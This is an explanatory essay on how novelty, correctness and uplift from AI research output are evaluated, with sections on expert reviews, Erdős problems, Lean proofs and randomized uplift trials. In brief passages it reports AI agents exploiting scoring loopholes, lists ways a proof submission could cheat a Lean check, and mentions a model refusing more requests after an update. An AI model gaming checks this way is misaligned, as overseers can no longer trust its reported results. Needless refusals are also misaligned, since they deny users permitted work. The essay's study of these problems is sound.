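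The result depended on which human text the model's output was compared with. Merrill and colleagues first used documents held out from the Pile, but a quarter of these shared a sequence of 50 tokens with the training data. The model's output looked more original than these documents. The figures above come from a second comparison, with Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete.

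Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combine many sequence lengths into one number, the Creativity Index. For each length *n*, they find uniq(*n*), the share of a text's words that lie outside every matching sequence of *n* or more words. They then add up the shares from a minimum length *L*:

Creativity Index = uniq(*L*) + uniq(*L* + 1) + uniq(*L* + 2) + …

In the sentence about coffee and stroke, uniq(*n*) is zero at *n* = 5. It is 1/9 from *n* = 6 to *n* = 8, because only "coffee" lies outside a match, and rises to 1 at *n* = 9.

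Lu and colleagues searched 900 million web documents for matches to novels, poems and speeches. Human authors scored 66.2% higher on the index on average than models of the time, such as ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 Chat. For novels the gap was 52.2%, and it grew to 102.5% when close paraphrases also counted as matches, so some of the models' apparently new wording was a light rewrite of existing text. The researchers removed documents that copied, quoted or cited each text, so that famous authors would not match copies of their own work. This was necessary, but it meant that they checked human and machine texts against slightly different corpora. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) also found that the index applies less widely because it is sensitive and depends on the corpus.

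OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) shows individual matches instead of a score. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of a model's training data for distinctive passages from the model's answer and returns the documents that contain them, usually within seconds. In one example, the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story matched fan fiction about hobbits. In another, a calculation in a correct answer to a competition problem appeared word for word in the training data. The researchers warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output or supports it.

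Finding no match is also weak evidence of originality. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for longer pieces of code whose variables had been renamed, because each new name interrupts the match.

Unusual wording is not a reliable sign of creativity either. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers made 8,618 judgements of expressions in fiction by people and models. An expression counted as creative if a writer found it original, meaningful and right for its context. Writers judged the quarter of expressions with the most novel wording not creative about 91% of the time. A low rate of creativity was to be expected, since writers found expressions original in only about 7% of judgements overall, and more novel wording did raise the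 odds that an expression was judged creative. But some creative expressions scored among the least novel, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers".

Padmakumar, Chen and Pan (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, try to exclude novel nonsense by taking the harmonic mean of n-gram novelty and a quality score, so a text must do well on both to score high. This doesn't help with familiar wording, so with 3-grams the claim about coffee and stroke would still score zero, whatever its quality.

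### Asking experts whether an idea is new

Measures of wording can't establish whether an idea is new, so researchers have asked experts. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, who each wrote a research proposal on one of seven topics. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 49 proposals on the same topics. For each topic, it first generated 4,000 short ideas, all but about 200 of which were near-duplicates. For a third set of 49, one of the study's authors picked the system's best proposals. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing who or what had produced each idea.

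On a scale from 1 to 10, the average novelty score was 4.84 for human ideas, 5.64 for the ideas the system selected and 5.81 for those picked by hand. Both differences from the human score were statistically significant. The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs during the study. Si and colleagues also split each idea's reviewers into two groups, which agreed on whether the idea was among the best or the worst only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

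In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea. Humans had written 19 of the ideas, and the system had generated 24. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, again blind to the source, scored the results. The novelty score of the system's ideas fell from 5.78 to 4.73, while that of human ideas stayed at about 4.9. The drop was significantly larger for the system's ideas, but the final difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

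The fall probably reflects a change in how reviewers judged the ideas, because carrying out an idea doesn't change whether someone had it before, and the study's rules did not allow substantial changes to the proposed methods. Reviewers now had results and code, and may have found an idea less original once they saw that it worked poorly. The predicted effectiveness of the system's ideas had averaged 6.00, but their effectiveness in practice scored 4.13.

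The scores are for a 2024 model, so they provide little evidence of what models can propose in late 2026. They still show how much a novelty score can change while the idea stays the same.

### Asking experts to find the source

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 expert researchers to presume that model-written documents were plagiarised and to look for their sources. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals generated with code from Si and colleagues, four were proposals that team had published as examples, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system.

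The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. Of the 50 documents, 18 (36%) scored 4 or 5, and only two scored 1. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers who had written the supposed sources, who confirmed 12 of the 4s and 5s (24% of all documents), including seven 5s. The pair could not reach some of the other researchers.

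Two of the four example proposals were among the confirmed cases. One, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", followed a 2023 paper on measuring how uncertain a language model is, but renamed its parts. For instance, it called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". A measure of shared wording would have missed most of the overlap.

The experts were told to presume plagiarism, which may have made them too ready to find it. In four cases, the source's authors lowered the score by two points or more. A score of 4 also may not show that an idea is old, because plenty of respected research combines known methods. The share is 14% if only confirmed 5s count. The study included no human-written proposals, so it can't show whether models borrow more than people do.

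### Why the two methods disagree

Reviewers can judge how new an idea is only against what they already know. Suppose a proposal copies a little-known paper that each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of having read. The chance that none of them has read it is 0.8³, or 51%. Even a reviewer who has read the paper may not recognise it if the proposal renames its ideas. A model trained on far more papers than any reviewer has read could therefore seem original by borrowing from papers the reviewers haven't read. A human proposal that draws on well-known papers could seem less original even if it copies nothing.

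Reviewers in the first study looked for earlier work, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to papers as evidence that an idea was not new. But they spent about half an hour on each review and also had to judge feasibility, excitement and likely effectiveness, while the experts in Gupta and Pruthi's study had only one question to answer.

A search can show that an idea is old, but it can rarely show that one is new, just as it can rarely confirm that "no study has shown" something. This can distort the results of a benchmark such as *PRISM* (2026), which checks peer reviewers' statements about novelty against retrieved papers. The statement "this is new" gains support whenever the search finds nothing similar, while "this is not new" needs a specific earlier paper. The system with the best-supported statements also called contributions new most often, in 83% of its statements, compared with 62%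 for human reviewers.

### Automatic checks for old ideas

Finding the source is also the hardest part for software. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When two language models were given a proposal and its source together, each identified about 89% of the copies. When they had to search for the source themselves, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 51.3% and GPT-4o 68.5%. The plagiarism service Turnitin detected none of the 36 it received.

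All 480 proposals were copies, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, added tests for false alarms. They rewrote 95 recent papers as 380 proposals, aiming for each proposal to share no more than 2% of its 6-grams with its source. Measured by wording, such a copy is at least 98% new relative to its source. They gave each checker a small pool of earlier papers, first with the source and then without it. They also collected 400 model-written ideas that a good checker should accept. A language model had compared these ideas with later papers and judged that each contained at least one contribution researchers later published.

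| Checker | Copies rejected, source in pool | Copies rejected, source removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 of 380 | 359 of 380 | 96.0% |
| The AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 of 380 | 91 of 380 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 of 380 | 31 of 380 | 3.8% |
| ARC (compares words) | 85 of 380 | 0 of 380 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 of 380 | 18 of 380 | 1.5% |

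The first four checkers come from systems that generate research ideas, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues built the fifth. The filter in the first row caught every copy because it rejected nearly everything. The same filter removed only about 1% of proposals in Gupta and Pruthi's study, which used an older model and searched the wider literature. Saying that ideas "passed a novelty check" therefore means little without also stating the model, the papers searched and the false-alarm rate.

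ClaimNov splits a proposal into two or three claims about what it contributes, finds similar claims in earlier papers, and rates from 1 to 5 how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. A stronger model then uses these ratings to decide whether the proposal is new. Most good research has some old parts, and false alarms rose from 1.5% to 56.8% when the researchers replaced this last step with a rule that rejected a proposal if any central claim was old.

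These results probably overstate how well ClaimNov would do in practice. The pools for the disguised papers held at most 20 papers, so the test covers comparison but hardly any of the search. The same model, Sonnet 4.6, also wrote the disguises and made the final judgements.

### Scores for novelty and insight

Many researchers skip the search and ask a language model to rate novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared such ratings with those of experts. A language model reconstructed the research questions behind published papers, and other models wrote questions from the same background reading. For each of 50 pairs, two experts and two model judges decided whether the published paper's question or one by GPT-5.5 was less obvious.

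| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The two experts agreed on only 60% of pairs, but both leaned the opposite way from the models. They found many of the generated questions narrow and tied too closely to the background papers. A measure of similarity in meaning did not capture this, and scored the authors' own questions as closer to those papers. The experts' preference also differs from the 2024 result, in which reviewers rated model-written ideas as more novel. This study compared the generated questions with ones that had led to published papers, a tougher standard than ideas written for a study.

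*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 finished solutions by AI agents to AI research and development tasks. Only three (1.2%) still counted as novel after manual review. The rest mostly combined established techniques, and agents that departed from these techniques were more likely to exploit a loophole in the scoring than to produce a valid new approach. The agents' task was to optimise AI systems, so the rate may not apply to more open-ended research.

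Evaluations of research reports often use "insight" to mean something other than novelty. *CompareDR* (2026) divides insight into reasoning and synthesis, and defines synthesis as integrating findings and making them useful for the task. A report could score well on synthesis without reaching a new conclusion. *InsightPro* (2026), which rates research proposals, has judges score "conceptual novelty" from the proposal alone and "contribution" by comparing the proposal with earlier work. Only the comparison can show that someone has already published the idea.

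Other benchmarks compare a report with a prepared list of insights. *DRBench* (2025) does this and leaves room for a few extra findings, but its developers acknowledge that the design limits how well they can reward new ones. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (2026) asks its question writers for unique, verifiable answers that are not directly on the internet, such as an unnoticed correlation between two datasets. This makes synthesis easy to grade because someone has already worked out the answer.

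## New results in mathematics and cryptography as test cases

Reviewers who rate a research idea have to guess whether it will work and whether anyone has had it before. In mathematics, a complete proof settles whether a result is correct, and a computer can sometimes check the proof, but there is no comparable way to settle whether the result is new.

### Erdős problems with answers already in print

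The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, started a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found answers to ten problems "listed as open" there. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Fortune's *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) quotes Bloom's reply that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) explains that "open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a paper with a solution.

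GPT-5 had found such papers, so its ten answers were retrieved facts, though Weil had announced them as new mathematics. The search was still useful. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney point out that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that someone had already solved.

The mistake soon happened again. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two hobbyists in their early twenties, used GPT-5.2 on batches of the problems. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, saying it might be the first of the problems that a language model had solved by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January the pair had a solution to problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

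### A trial on 700 problems

Google DeepMind had meanwhile tried all 700 problems then open on Bloom's list, using Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia includes a verifier that reads its proofs and rejects those that look wrong. The verifier passed 212 answers, which human mathematicians then marked.

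| Verdict on the answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not mean to ask | 50 |
| Correct, and the agent found the solution in the literature | 5 |
| Correct, but people later found an earlier solution | 4 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |
| No clear verdict | 12 |

The four new solutions are 0.6% of the problems, and two of them answer only part of a problem. The team's experts thought none of the four would make a research paper by itself. Nobody graded the 488 answers that the verifier rejected, so the agent may have solved a few more.

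The 50 answers to the wrong question came from copying errors, missing conditions and technical terms with more than one meaning. In problem 75, Erdős's own wording was at fault. The proofs were valid, so checking only their logic would not have caught any of these mistakes.

The slowest part of the work was finding out whether the correct solutions were new. The team at one stage counted nine new solutions, but the count fell to four as people found earlier solutions to the other problems. None were removed because of a mathematical error. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the count as five, presumably from an earlier version of the paper. The answer to problem 1089 was in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed not to know that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 was a variant of a question in China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical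 Olympiad.

Feng and colleagues read the agent's logs for the four rediscoveries and found no sign that it had copied the published solutions. The agent could still have learned them in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". Such an answer would look synthesised to readers and the system's developers even if the model was in effect recalling it.

Human marking did not always settle whether an answer was correct either. Five mathematicians marked the agent's first answer to problem 1051, which became the most interesting of the four new results. Four accepted it, but the fifth objected that an important step relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems", and discussion did not resolve the disagreement. The paper prints the answer from another run instead.

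Results can also be new to different degrees. Barreto, who joined the DeepMind paper as a co-author, stresses that the solution to problem 728 closely follows earlier human arguments.

Bloom's site listed 565 solved and 652 open problems when Quanta Magazine published its article in August 2026. A separate page, started by the mathematician Terence Tao, records what AI contributed. Earlier that year, Scientific American cited that page in reporting that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025, mostly by searching the literature. A change from "open" to "solved" may therefore reflect a new proof or a better search, and readers need Tao's page to tell which.

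### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Here ζ is the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), he posted a four-page note and the source code of a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than a paper.

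The code is about 17 million lines long. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. Lean's users did not have to read it, because a formal proof is a certificate that a computer can check. Lean turns the code into a complete chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules.

The next day the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. It confirmed four things:

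1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people did this and got the same exported proof.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several checkers, some of them written by outsiders in other programming languages, accept the exported proof.

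The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate set of checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1.48 million declarations behind the main theorems. These theorems also cover a more general form of the hypothesis. A 76,000-line version, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, followed on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

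This result needs a much less extensive literature search than the DeepMind team's. Mathematicians had been looking for a proof for 167 years, so it is hard to imagine that one sat unnoticed in an old journal. The problem's fame is therefore the main evidence that the proof is new. The Lean check adds no evidence of novelty, since Lean can also verify proofs of known theorems. Claude had already produced another huge Lean proof, described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. It was the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a community project with the same goal, compiled the code and concluded that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

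### What people still have to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. For example, by Lean's convention, 3 − 5 equals 0 in the natural numbers, because they include no negatives. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore become easier to prove, or false, without looking any different.

Someone who knows the subject has to read the final statement and every definition it depends on. For the Riemann hypothesis, this was a small part of the code. Most of the 17 million lines contain intermediate steps, and a strange definition in one of those can't change what the final theorem means. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had also described the formal statement before the proof existed, so nobody could have worded it to suit Claude's argument.

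Adamczewski and Bloom built a test for AI systems from open problems, and in *FrontierMath Erdős* they list the ways of cheating they guarded against. A submission could prove a theorem that only resembles the right one, redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivial, or add the desired result as an axiom, which Lean would then accept without proof. They use a tool called Comparator, which requires the statement and its definitions to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and then runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

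Users still have to trust the checking software. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean accepting a few lines of code as a proof of the theorem. The theorem is true, but the code exploited a bug and proved nothing. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Running several independent checkers reduces this risk, since a flaw in one is unlikely to be in all of them. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof have also been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

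### Factoring a number and attacking a signature scheme

Some results in cryptography are much simpler to check. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and researchers measure progress in factoring against a published list of challenge numbers. Cook's *New RSA number factored* reports that Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) number. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) prints the larger of its two prime factors, and anyone can confirm that it divides RSA-260 with a single division.

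Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor the 896-bit number RSA-896, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). The factors were not publicly known before, but the AI agents used mostly existing methods, adapting open-source software to run on graphics processors. Multiplying the factors doesn't show how much of the work the AI did, so readers have to rely on what the people who ran it report.

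An attack on a cryptographic scheme is harder to confirm. HAWK, which nobody had deployed, was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. In July 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that a model working with one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. With no factors to multiply, experts have to follow the argument and judge how much computing the attack would take, since an attack that works in principle may need far too much to run at full size.

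The best evidence that the attack works came from HAWK's designers, who withdrew the scheme the next day. They knew it better than anyone and had good reason to look for a mistake in the attack. The evidence that the attack was new is also fairly good, because experts had spent two years reviewing HAWK without reporting it.

### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key makes checking easy, but only if the key is right. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests AI agents on previously unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A program compares each final answer with the human authors' answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of 50 problems correctly. Several of its answers had at first counted as wrong, until the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

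When a model is this accurate, a few wrong answer keys can affect its score more than its own errors do. If three of the 50 keys were wrong, a model that made no mistakes would score 94%, and a model that repeated the three human mistakes would score 100%. Rechecking the answers marked wrong helps, but it can only raise the score, because it misses problems where the model and the key share an error. Grading only the final answer also doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it was sound.

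These problems also test novelty in a limited sense. The model could not have copied the answers from a paper, but someone had already solved every problem, since there was an answer key.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because mathematicians want understanding and solving the problems is only a proxy for it. Harris (2026) had made a similar point about the purpose of mathematics in June, in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*.

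The Riemann proof shows that a result can now be certain before anyone can explain it. The Lean community certified the proof a day after its release, and a day later Rubinstein posted the 265-page second draft of a guide for human readers. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but proves none of them outright. Before proof checkers, referees had to follow an argument well enough to accept it, so acceptance brought at least some understanding. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes this change as trust moving "from the referee to the Lean compiler". Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read.

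But solving a problem can also lead to understanding. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. It used algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Nine mathematicians studied the proof and published a simpler version with their comments. Bloom and three others later used related techniques to disprove a version of another well-known conjecture. The model's answer was valuable partly because it was short and clear enough for people to take ideas from it, which a certificate of correctness would not have guaranteed.

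### Successes without failures

None of these cases shows how often AI succeeds, because a success rate depends on the number of problems tried as well as the number solved. Adamczewski and Bloom quote a lecture in which Tao said, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Reports also often omit the cost of the failed attempts and the amount of human help.

Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven have tried to record the failures by building a database of attempts on Erdős problems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* uses it to give a success rate of 1% to 2% for the models of early 2026. But on Ivanisvili and Seven's site, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" means only that a model claimed to have a solution.

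In May 2026 a second DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 problems, or 2.5%, with every proof checked in Lean. The nine were formal statements, and some covered only a part or a variant of a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom count seven underlying problems, four of which the agent unambiguously resolved.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tests models on a list of problems fixed in advance. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that seemed especially hard and interesting, and each of five models had one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five. It resolved problem 74 in all six attempts, but problems 548 and 571 in only one attempt out of three. The reported cost of all the attempts is over $220,000, which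 includes 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures that resolved nothing. If only the proof for problem 548 had been announced, readers would have learned of one run that cost $363, and not of the failed attempts.

That rate applies to one set of very hard problems and to the models of September 2026, and AI has since produced many more results. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50*. A reader can't calculate a success rate from the 372 without knowing how many other problems the company's model tried. Counts drawn from the literature have the same gap, because mathematicians rarely write a paper about a problem that their AI failed to solve. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, with outcomes that a language model had labelled from the authors' own descriptions.

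## How uplift trials are designed

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, then compare their results to estimate what the model adds. Random assignment should make the groups similar in skill on average, so a large difference between them is probably due to the model. A list of problems that AI has solved lacks this comparison, so it doesn't show what people could have done without AI.

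If *Y* is the outcome, such as the share of people who complete a task, then:

uplift = average *Y* with model and search − average *Y* with search alone

uplift ratio = average *Y* with model and search / average *Y* with search alone

Suppose that in one trial 2% of people complete the task with search alone and 8% with search and a model, and that in another trial the shares are 50% and 56%. The difference in both is six percentage points, or 60 more successes per 1,000 people, but the ratio is 4 in the first trial and 1.12 in the second. The ratio is more informative when the concern is that a model lets people do a task almost nobody could do before, but it is also less stable. If the 2% is one person out of 50, one more success in that group would cut the ratio from 4 to 2.

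Some trials report an odds ratio instead, which compares the number of successes per failure between groups. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report an odds ratio of 4.16, but describe it as novices with language models being 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.5. The gap between the two measures is much wider for common outcomes. For example, a rise from 50% to 90% is a ratio of 1.8 but an odds ratio of 9.

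### Tasks that hide an effect

Suppose a model triples everyone's odds of success. The success rate would rise from 50% to 75% on a moderately hard task, from 1% to about 3% on a nearly impossible one, and from 97% to about 99% on a very easy one. With 100 people in each group, the last two gains are each about two extra successes, which could easily be chance. A trial that finds no effect on a nearly impossible or very easy task is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't help.

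Small trials can miss large effects. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run uplift studies or were running them in mid-2025. The studies they discussed had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. If 110 people are split evenly and half the control group succeeds, the trial needs a true effect of about 26 percentage points to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which raises the required effect to about 32 points.

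Researchers can also adjust the difficulty. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests adding obstacles such as a time limit, missing reagents or mislabelled samples, which people without AI may struggle to diagnose. This stops the control group from doing so well that there is no room for improvement. The choice of obstacles also affects the measured uplift, which will be higher if models are good at diagnosing them.

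### People, training and time

Novices usually have more to gain from a model than experts, but they are also less likely to notice its mistakes. In *CANDY* (2025), a study of fact-checking in Chinese, people with an elementary-school education judged older claims correctly 58.3% of the time on their own and 79.3% with a model, a gain of 21 points. Master's students using the same model gained 12 points, from 73.0% to 85.0%. Each group had only 12 people, and the baseline was no help rather than search.

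Researchers often cannot recruit the people they most want to study. In trials of biological weapons risk, they cannot recruit terrorists, so they use students or professionals, whose motives differ. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a study of legal work had used law students because lawyers' time cost too much.

Participants' skill with AI affects the result, as does their skill in the subject. Another practitioner expected little uplift for someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might do well after six months of practice. Training participants moves the result away from what untrained users achieve now and towards what practised users can achieve. Training can also become part of what the trial measures, as in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), where the model group received both access to language models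 and training in using them, so the comparison measures the combined effect.

The time limit can create or remove a measured effect. Suppose a task takes everyone three hours with search and one hour with a model. With a two-hour limit, everyone in the model group finishes and nobody in the control group does. With a four-hour limit, everyone finishes, so the uplift in completion is zero even though the model saves two hours. But more time doesn't always help the control group catch up. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and the control group's scores hardly changed over time, while the model group's rose on most tasks.

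### Grading and the choice of outcome

A model can make an answer longer and more fluent without making it better. Graders may also favour or penalise answers they know had help from a model, so trials often hide this information, though hiding it completely is difficult. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, responses from the model group were about 38 words longer on average and more often contained step-by-step lists, a style many graders would recognise. Five of the study's eight task sets avoided this problem by offering fixed options, but choosing the right option does not show that a person can do the work.

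Participants usually know whether they are using a chatbot, so their expectations can affect how hard they try and how much they trust the answers. Practitioners disagree on whether to treat this as a bias or as part of how people use AI.

The outcome measure can also be too coarse or too narrow. If a trial measures only whether people finish a long project, and nobody does, it will show no uplift even if the model group got much further. Several practitioners therefore prefer to score each step separately. One warned that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful goal doesn't rule out uplift on untested routes.

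### Control groups that also use AI

An internet-only control group is now hard to arrange, because Google places machine-written summaries called AI Overviews above many of its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* points out that many users may not realise a machine wrote these summaries, so participants can break a trial's rules without knowing it.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded AI overviews on about 42% of searches by American participants in January and February 2026. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found them on 51.5% of its most representative set of queries. Overviews appeared more often for questions and longer queries, which participants working on a research task are likely to type.

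Researchers have tried several ways to keep AI from the control group. Zhang and colleagues told the control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI Overviews. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* supplied laptops and phones with firewalls that blocked all known language-model tools. Agarwal and Sen wrote a browser extension that removed the overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Participants generally didn't notice, so this is one of the few designs in which people did not know which group they were in.

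Search engines also keep changing. Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, reported in August that some AI overviews had begun to appear fully expanded, with a box for follow-up questions. Two trials that describe their control as "Google search" may therefore have used quite different tools.

Even with a clean search engine, participants can use a chatbot at home, a risk that *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls using AI "after hours". In a drug trial, by contrast, the control group usually can't get the drug. If the model helps, this kind of contamination makes the measured uplift too small:

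measured uplift = (share of model group using the model − share of control group using it) × effect of using it

Suppose using the model raises the success rate by 20 points. If 90% of the model group and 30% of the control group use it, the measured uplift is 0.6 × 20, or 12 points. Researchers who know both shares can divide 12 by 0.6 to recover the 20. This assumes that group assignment affects results only by changing who uses the model. If the effect varies between people, the result is the average effect for those who used the model only because of the group they were in.

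It is difficult to tell who in the control group cheated by using AI. Practitioners suggested monitoring the group, or offering an amnesty after the study so that people could admit to using AI without losing their pay. Bonuses for good results encourage people to work hard, but also to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants on the written tasks by the hour with no bonus, which reduced the temptation to cheat but may also have reduced their effort.

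Whether AI use in the control group is a flaw depends on the trial's purpose. If the trial is meant to measure how much AI has changed what people can do, the control group must work without it. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may want to know how much more people can do with it than with the models they already have. In that case, the control group should have an older or freely available model.

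### Models that change and baselines that drift

Paskov and colleagues describe nine problems with uplift studies, most of them familiar from other trials. The only one they class as specific to language models is that the model can change during the study without anyone telling the researchers. One practitioner saw a model start refusing more requests even though its name stayed the same.

If an update reaches everyone in the model group at once, the trial can still give a valid estimate of the effect of a product that changed during the study. If only some participants have the new version, it is unclear what the result describes. Researchers sometimes change the models on purpose. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 when it came out halfway through their study, to imitate real conditions. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.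 *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises fixing the version for the whole study, though this requires a developer willing to keep it available.

The baseline can also change from one trial to the next. Suppose each trial uses the previous model as the control, and each of six new models raises the success rate by five points over the one before. Each trial would show a gain of only five points, although the total gain over search alone would be 30. One practitioner called this a "boiling frog" problem. Including a group without AI in every trial would show the total gain, but participants' skills also change. A participant in 2026 has probably had much more practice with chatbots than one in 2024, so a larger uplift in a later trial may be due to the users' skill rather than the model.

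### Separating retrieval from generation

A trial with two groups measures the effect of access to the whole model. If the model group does better, the model may have found the right page in seconds, or it may have combined sources, explained a method or worked out something that isn't on any page. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from each. If nearly all of it came from finding pages, a better search engine might help just as much, and users could check what they had found by opening the source.

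A third group could separate the two. Its members would have search and a model that could only find passages and quote them, with software rejecting any output that did not match a source word for word. This design is an inference from the logic of such trials, not an established protocol. If *S*, *Q* and *M* are the average outcomes with search alone, with the quoting model and with the full model, then:

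*M* − *S* = (*Q* − *S*) + (*M* − *Q*)

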